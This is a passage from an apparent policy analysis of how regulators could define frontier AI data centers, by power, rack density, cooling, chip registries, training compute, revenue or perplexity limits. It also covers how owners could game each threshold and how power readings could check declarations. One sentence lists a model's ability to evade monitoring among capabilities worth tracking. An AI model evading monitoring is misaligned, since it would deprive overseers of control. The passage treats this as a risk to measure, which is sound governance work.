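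The largest AI systems use more power than they used to, even though they have become more efficient. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the most powerful version of Google's training supercomputer in 2025 did 3,600 times as much computing as the 2017 version. Performance per watt rose only 29-fold, so its power draw rose 123-fold. Google used the efficiency gains to build far larger systems, and its competitors have done much the same.

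According to Epoch AI, Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had the highest power capacity of any AI supercomputer in January 2019, at 13 megawatts. A 20-megawatt threshold would have covered no AI supercomputer at the time. Today's record site has 52 times that much power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

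A 20-megawatt threshold will therefore keep covering the largest sites but miss more and more of the sites that reach a fixed capability. Scher and Thiergart similarly think that watching the actors with the most compute may be enough if the concern is the best AI at a given time, but that monitoring has to expand if the concern is a particular level of capability.

### Rack density and liquid cooling become less specific to AI

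A threshold of 20 kilowatts per rack weakens in two ways. Ordinary servers are using more power, so more racks without AI chips reach the threshold. Racks that stay under it can also do more AI computing. Twenty kilowatts supports about 10 H100-equivalents with hardware like that in Omaha's first building, and would support about 100 with the hardware projected for the fifth building.

Lawmakers could raise the rack-density threshold to exclude ordinary servers, but more AI computing would then fall below it. Lowering the threshold would capture more of both. No single threshold can separate the two, because their rack densities overlap.

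Unlike power draw and rack density, liquid cooling has no numerical threshold to adjust. Google has cooled its training chips with liquid since 2018, and most large AI sites will probably keep using liquid cooling, so a test based on it may not miss many more of them. But the test will cover more ordinary data centers as their servers get hotter and their owners install liquid cooling.

These changes would affect the Moratorium Act's physical test, which requires more than 20 megawatts and either a dense rack or liquid cooling. Once nearly every large data center has at least one 20-kilowatt rack, the second requirement will exclude almost no sites except those that owners designed to escape the test, so the result will depend mostly on power.

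### Visible cooling equipment

A more efficient cluster needs less cooling equipment for the same compute. Satellite searches may stop working for sites smaller than about 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents. At the efficiency projected for Omaha's Building 5, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 2 megawatts, and a 10-megawatt site could have about 50,000.

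Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which an enforcement method stops working its "enforcement breaking point." For satellite images, this point depends on megawatts, so as chips become more efficient, a site can hold more compute without being detected. Better algorithms weaken enforcement further by reducing the number of chips a violation requires.

The largest sites will remain easy to see. For them, the main problem is that new cooling designs make it harder to estimate their power draw from the number and size of the fans.

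The table summarizes how each proxy is likely to change if lawmakers leave it alone.

| Proxy | If "frontier" means the largest sites | If "frontier" means a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| Power above a fixed threshold | More false alarms, few misses | More misses |
| Rack density above a fixed threshold | More false alarms | More false alarms from ordinary servers, more misses among low-density AI racks |
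| Liquid cooling | More false alarms | More false alarms, more misses if small air-cooled sites become capable enough |
| Visible cooling equipment | Still detects sites, but gives less certain estimates of power | More misses |

### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

A law could specify a lower threshold for each year. If the schedule offset only hardware gains, a 20-megawatt threshold would fall to about 14 megawatts after one year, 10 after two and 7 after three. Developers would know the thresholds in advance, and lawmakers would not have to amend the law for each change.

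Hardware doesn't improve at a steady rate. If a law had lowered its threshold at a constant annual rate after 2021 to track Google's chips, the threshold would have been far too strict for two years and too lenient by 2025. The rate of software improvement is so uncertain that any schedule based on it could be wrong by orders of magnitude within a few years.

A falling threshold would also create a problem for sites under construction. A developer who began a 15-megawatt site today and took two years to finish would open it under a 10-megawatt threshold. The law would have to apply the threshold from the year of the permit, or developers could plan a site below the threshold and still be covered when it opened. Applying the old threshold would encourage them to collect permits early.

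### Tying the threshold to the largest sites

A law could instead cover every site with at least a tenth as much IT power as the largest. The threshold would be about 104 megawatts now and 226 megawatts when the Wisconsin site is finished. This would keep the law from covering more sites just because the whole industry was growing. Kumar and Manning found the same effect for a moving threshold on training compute in their forecast of AI models.

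Someone would have to determine the size of the largest site, and even specialists' figures differ. Epoch AI's database puts Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, while its *Trends in AI* puts it at 1.5 million. Power estimates are uncertain too, although a regulator could require owners to report the true figures.

The choice of measure also affects which sites a rule would cover. Huawei's Horinger site has about 16 percent of the record site's IT power but only 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute. A rule covering sites with at least a tenth of the record would include Horinger if it were based on power and exclude it if it were based on compute.

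The more serious problem is that a threshold tied to the largest sites would rise while the power needed for a given capability fell. In 2028, a site just under 226 megawatts could have more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency projected for Omaha's Building 5. That is about as many as Epoch AI's database lists for Colossus 2 today, and the site would also have better software. One company could also exempt many of its competitors by building a much larger site. A relative threshold suits a rule about the leading developers, but not one about capabilities that are dangerous whoever has them.

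### Periodic review

A regulator that reviewed the threshold each year could respond to new chips and better evidence about software. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its first limits on chip exports after a year. But NHTSA changed its tests for light trucks about seventeen years after it first considered doing so, so allowing an agency to review a threshold doesn't guarantee that it will change it. If Congress writes the number into a statute without letting an agency adjust it, every change needs another act of Congress.

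A law could combine the two methods by scheduling threshold reductions for hardware gains and leaving software gains to a review. Estimates of *h* agree well enough to support a modest automatic reduction, which the regulator could correct after an unusually good or bad generation of chips. Estimates of *s* still vary too much to use in a formula. The review would need a deadline, after which the scheduled threshold would take effect if the regulator had not acted.

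### The objection that low thresholds cover ordinary users

Each reduction in the power threshold brings in more people whom the law was not meant to cover. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data center power went to uses other than AI, and warn that wider monitoring can threaten privacy or expose military sites. A threshold of 1 megawatt would cover many university clusters and corporate server rooms. The proposed federal energy survey, which starts at 1 megawatt, would have about 1,400 respondents, compared with 96 sites in Epoch AI's database.

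Scher and Thiergart nevertheless think that the risks from dangerous AI would outweigh the burdens of monitoring in most cases. Their argument is about international agreements to prevent catastrophes, and it is less persuasive for a domestic law that bans construction. A company without AI chips can easily file an annual form, but a ban could stop a hospital network from building a data center for its records.

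Lawmakers can reduce this conflict by using different thresholds for different duties. A low and falling threshold could require owners only to report their equipment, while a high threshold tied to the largest sites could trigger inspections or limits on construction. Utah's draft definition already sorts data centers into categories at 10 and 100 megawatts.

Separate thresholds would not help much if software improved tenfold every year. The reporting threshold would fall to the level of a single server within three years, and long before then the government would receive more forms than it could check.

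## Counting chips, compute or spending instead

Instead of measuring a building, a government could count a company's AI chips or the operations used to train a model, track the company's revenue or spending, or assess the quality of the finished model. All of these except revenue and spending are more directly related to AI capability than power draw is. Most are also harder for an outsider to observe.

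### Chip registries

A chip registry lists every AI chip with its serial number, owner and location. The factory makes the first entry, and each later holder updates it as the chip goes through testing, packaging (which joins the chip to its memory) and installation in a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, and seven of them include a registry.

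A registry is feasible because few companies can make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging method used for frontier AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today, so inspectors at a handful of plants could record nearly every new chip.

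A chip count does better than power on all three tests. A count weighted by each chip's speed would rank Colossus 2 above New Carlisle, while power does not. Spreading out racks or changing the cooling would not help an owner avoid a chip threshold, and neither would using many small sites if the threshold applied to all of a company's chips. The chipmaker could still design a chip that falls just outside the registry's definition, as Nvidia did for China. A threshold in H100-equivalents already accounts for faster chips, so only better software weakens it.

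Proposed agreements set very different thresholds. The lower threshold in this table comes from a 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and the higher one from a 2025 proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The last column uses 1.3 kilowatts per H100, which includes the chip's share of the server's power.

| Proposal | Threshold | In H100s | Server power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 16 | 0.02 MW |
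| Aguirre | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 50,000 to 100,000, depending on the number format | 65 to 130 MW |

The Moratorium Act's 20 megawatts falls between the two. The draft by Scher and colleagues would move larger clusters into monitored facilities, which would affect many university laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking works at any cluster size because officials follow each chip individually. But they accept that stealing or diverting enough chips becomes easier as the number needed falls, and sixteen H100s make up only two servers.

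### Smuggled, old and consumer chips

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centers and cloud providers (Deccan Chronicle, *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips*, 2026). A chip registry would need an honest entry at each of those steps.

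Inspectors can check the entries by sampling. Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips but has secretly sold 5 percent of them. An inspector who asked to see 60 chips chosen at random by serial number would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 percent were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 for the same chance. Sampling works only if the inspector can enter the building and the owner can't copy serial numbers onto other chips.

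A registry of chip locations also would not reveal remote use. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Tim Scott cites reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips may be where a registry would list them, so cloud providers would also have to record who rents them.

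Another gap is the roughly 4.5 million frontier AI chips already sold that researchers have not traced to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of these to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of small known companies and unknown owners. This gap should shrink relative to the world's total 8-bit computing capacity, which recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, today's chips would provide only about 15 percent of the total in two years, even if none broke or were retired. But better software would let those old chips do more.

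Consumer hardware is harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards and ordinary processors out of their analysis. Registering gaming cards would bring in millions of people who play games. A registry with a high threshold can safely exclude the cards, but excluding them is a problem if the threshold is 16 H100s. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has about a third of an H100's total processing performance, so 48 of them match 16 H100s in arithmetic. They have much less memory and slower links, so they are a poor substitute for training a large model, though a reasonable one for running a small model.

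### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

For most language models, a standard approximation gives the compute of the main training run:

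training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is almost four times the European threshold and less than half the Californian one.

Meta published both numbers, but most frontier developers keep them secret, so regulators depend largely on what developers report. The European Commission can demand information and designate a model itself, but it needs some reason to investigate. Outside estimates can be wrong. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimated the compute behind the company's Claude models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, says he stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced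 the frontier. The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

A threshold of 10²⁶ therefore misses some of the models it was meant for. McCandlish said that relying on it alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ instead. The company expects the change to affect it more than most rivals because it believes its training is more efficient. That makes the proposal more credible, though Anthropic could also benefit from rules that reach smaller competitors.

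The disclosure also weakens the case for power thresholds. At Stargate Abilene's efficiency, a site with 20 megawatts of IT power would need 118 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but only about two months for one of 5 × 10²⁵. backslashN worries that clusters too small for anyone to monitor may already be dangerous, or soon will be. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the strongest Claude models could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. He guesses that one of them used three times that much, and that newer methods could reproduce it with about 10²⁶. If he is right, the most dangerous capabilities still need a large run, but the margin is small.

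Both the European and Californian laws count a developer's own later training, such as reinforcement learning, towards the total. Under the European Commission's guidelines, however, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to improve the largest Llama 3 model without taking on those duties, even though that is more than the European threshold for a new model.

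A count of training compute leaves out inference, even though a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or if its owner runs many copies and keeps the best answer. The physical proxies capture inference better, because a site that runs models all day needs chips, electricity and cooling just as a training site does.

### Revenue and spending

Another approach is to regulate companies instead of models or buildings. SB 53 imposes its strictest duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Tax and financial records make revenue much easier to verify than training compute, and the threshold spares universities and small startups.

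But revenue measures commercial success. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product would have almost no revenue, however capable its models. A company whose revenue jumped from $100 million to $2 billion in one year would not face the stricter duties until the following year. SB 53 also limits those duties to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a company can avoid them by staying under either threshold.

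Spending on AI research is a closer measure of frontier AI work. A rule might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, including one that sells nothing. Whether a company is covered would then depend on which costs are counted. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, but that figure included only the rental value of the chips for the training itself, not earlier research and experiments. A threshold based on the final run would have treated V3 as a small project, while one based on all research spending might not have.

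Companies can also restructure to avoid being counted. A laboratory might pay for computing with shares instead of cash, or move its chips into a separate company that bills it over many years. It might describe the cost of generating training data as a cost of serving customers. Two companies could each own half of a joint venture, so neither clearly controls it. SB 53 counts affiliates, which prevents the simplest approach, dividing a business among subsidiaries. A rule that also counted long-term contracts and shared models would cover more of these arrangements, but it would be harder to apply.

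Lawyers and accountants can do all this without changing any chips, so the redesign may cost far less than changing a data center. Its benefit is also smaller, at least when the rule only requires reports. A fixed sum also buys more computing each year. If AI chips' performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 percent a year, $100 million will buy 3.3 times as much computing in three years as it does now.

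### Limiting models by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The calculation uses the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, over a test text of *N* tokens:

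loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

perplexity = *e*^loss

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, and lower values are better for both.

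Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI measured on its own code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. Progress on measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

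Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It measures a model after pre-training, so it leaves out everything the model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the scores behind this objection, from Anthropic's internal index of capabilities:

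| Models compared | Pre-training loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | Nearly equal | 127 and 142.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily raise the loss without weakening the model. He adds that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways.

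*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing one. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite, even if it is otherwise excellent. Auditors would notice that, but to catch subtler tricks they might have to read the training code and data, or briefly retrain the model to see what it can really do.

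Even honestly reported loss figures may not be comparable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. If one company splits a passage into 100 tokens and another splits it into 130, and their models predict the passage equally well, the second company's loss per token will be 23 percent lower. This is fairly easy to fix by measuring the loss per character on a shared test text.

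A more serious problem is that models with the same perplexity become more capable over time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that the capabilities of published models with the same perplexity grew 52 percent as fast as those of the best published models (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies would also keep discovering better pre-training methods that they weren't allowed to use in full, and capabilities could jump if someone stole the methods or the limit ended.

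Larsen and colleagues still support a limit as one part of a larger set of rules, because it would provide more time and auditors would probably catch the worst gaming. Kaplan would also track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to regulators' concerns than any count of chips or megawatts, but they can't help decide whether to approve a building because they require a model that already exists. They are also much easier to fake than a power reading, since a site that draws less power usually does less computing.

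### Physical features as a cross-check

Chip counts and training compute depend on honest declarations, which can be tested against power and cooling. Suppose a company declares that a site holds 10,000 H100s and nothing else. If each H100 accounts for 1.3 kilowatts of server power, servers use 88 percent of IT power, and the facility draws 1.3 watts for every watt of IT power, the site should draw about 19 megawatts at full load. If it runs at 60 to 80 percent of that on average, it would average 12 to 15 megawatts.

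| Average draw | What it suggests | Innocent explanations | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 MW | The declaration is plausible | | Nothing, beyond random checks |
| 30 MW | Undeclared equipment, up to about 5,600 more H100s or even more | Ordinary servers, inefficient cooling | Halls and chips missing from the declaration |
| 3 MW | Enough power for only about 1,600 of the chips at full load | Chips still in boxes, few customers | Serial numbers of the declared chips |

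The last row is relevant to smuggling. An intermediary that buys 10,000 chips for a data center and resells most of them has to explain why the building uses so little electricity.

The comparison can only catch large discrepancies. If 5 percent of the chips disappeared, normal variation in workload would hide the change, so inspectors would still need to sample serial numbers. The size of gap that justifies an investigation also has to depend on how accurate the evidence is. A regulator with meter readings might investigate a gap of 50 percent, but one with only satellite estimates of cooling capacity, which can be wrong by a factor of two, would need a much larger gap or other evidence.

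The same method can test claims about training. A site's chips, their speed and the number of days they ran set an upper limit on the operations it performed. Baker and colleagues also propose placing power meters and other sensors inside the data center. Inspectors would use them to estimate the site's total computing and check that the declared jobs add up to it. If a company's declared jobs accounted for only 60 percent of the total, it would have to explain the rest. They caution that this sensor method still has unsolved technical problems and would probably need separate, secure computers to analyze the results.

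If regulators use physical features only to check declarations, the declared chips or compute determine whether a rule covers a site, and a mismatch prompts an inspection. An air-cooled site with 12-kilowatt racks would have to declare its chips like any other, so the redesign that escapes the Moratorium Act's physical test wouldn't help its owner avoid the rule. A false alarm would lead to an inspection instead of a construction ban.

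An owner hiding 5,600 H100s could still try to account for the extra power by declaring thousands of web servers, but an inspector could then ask to see those servers.
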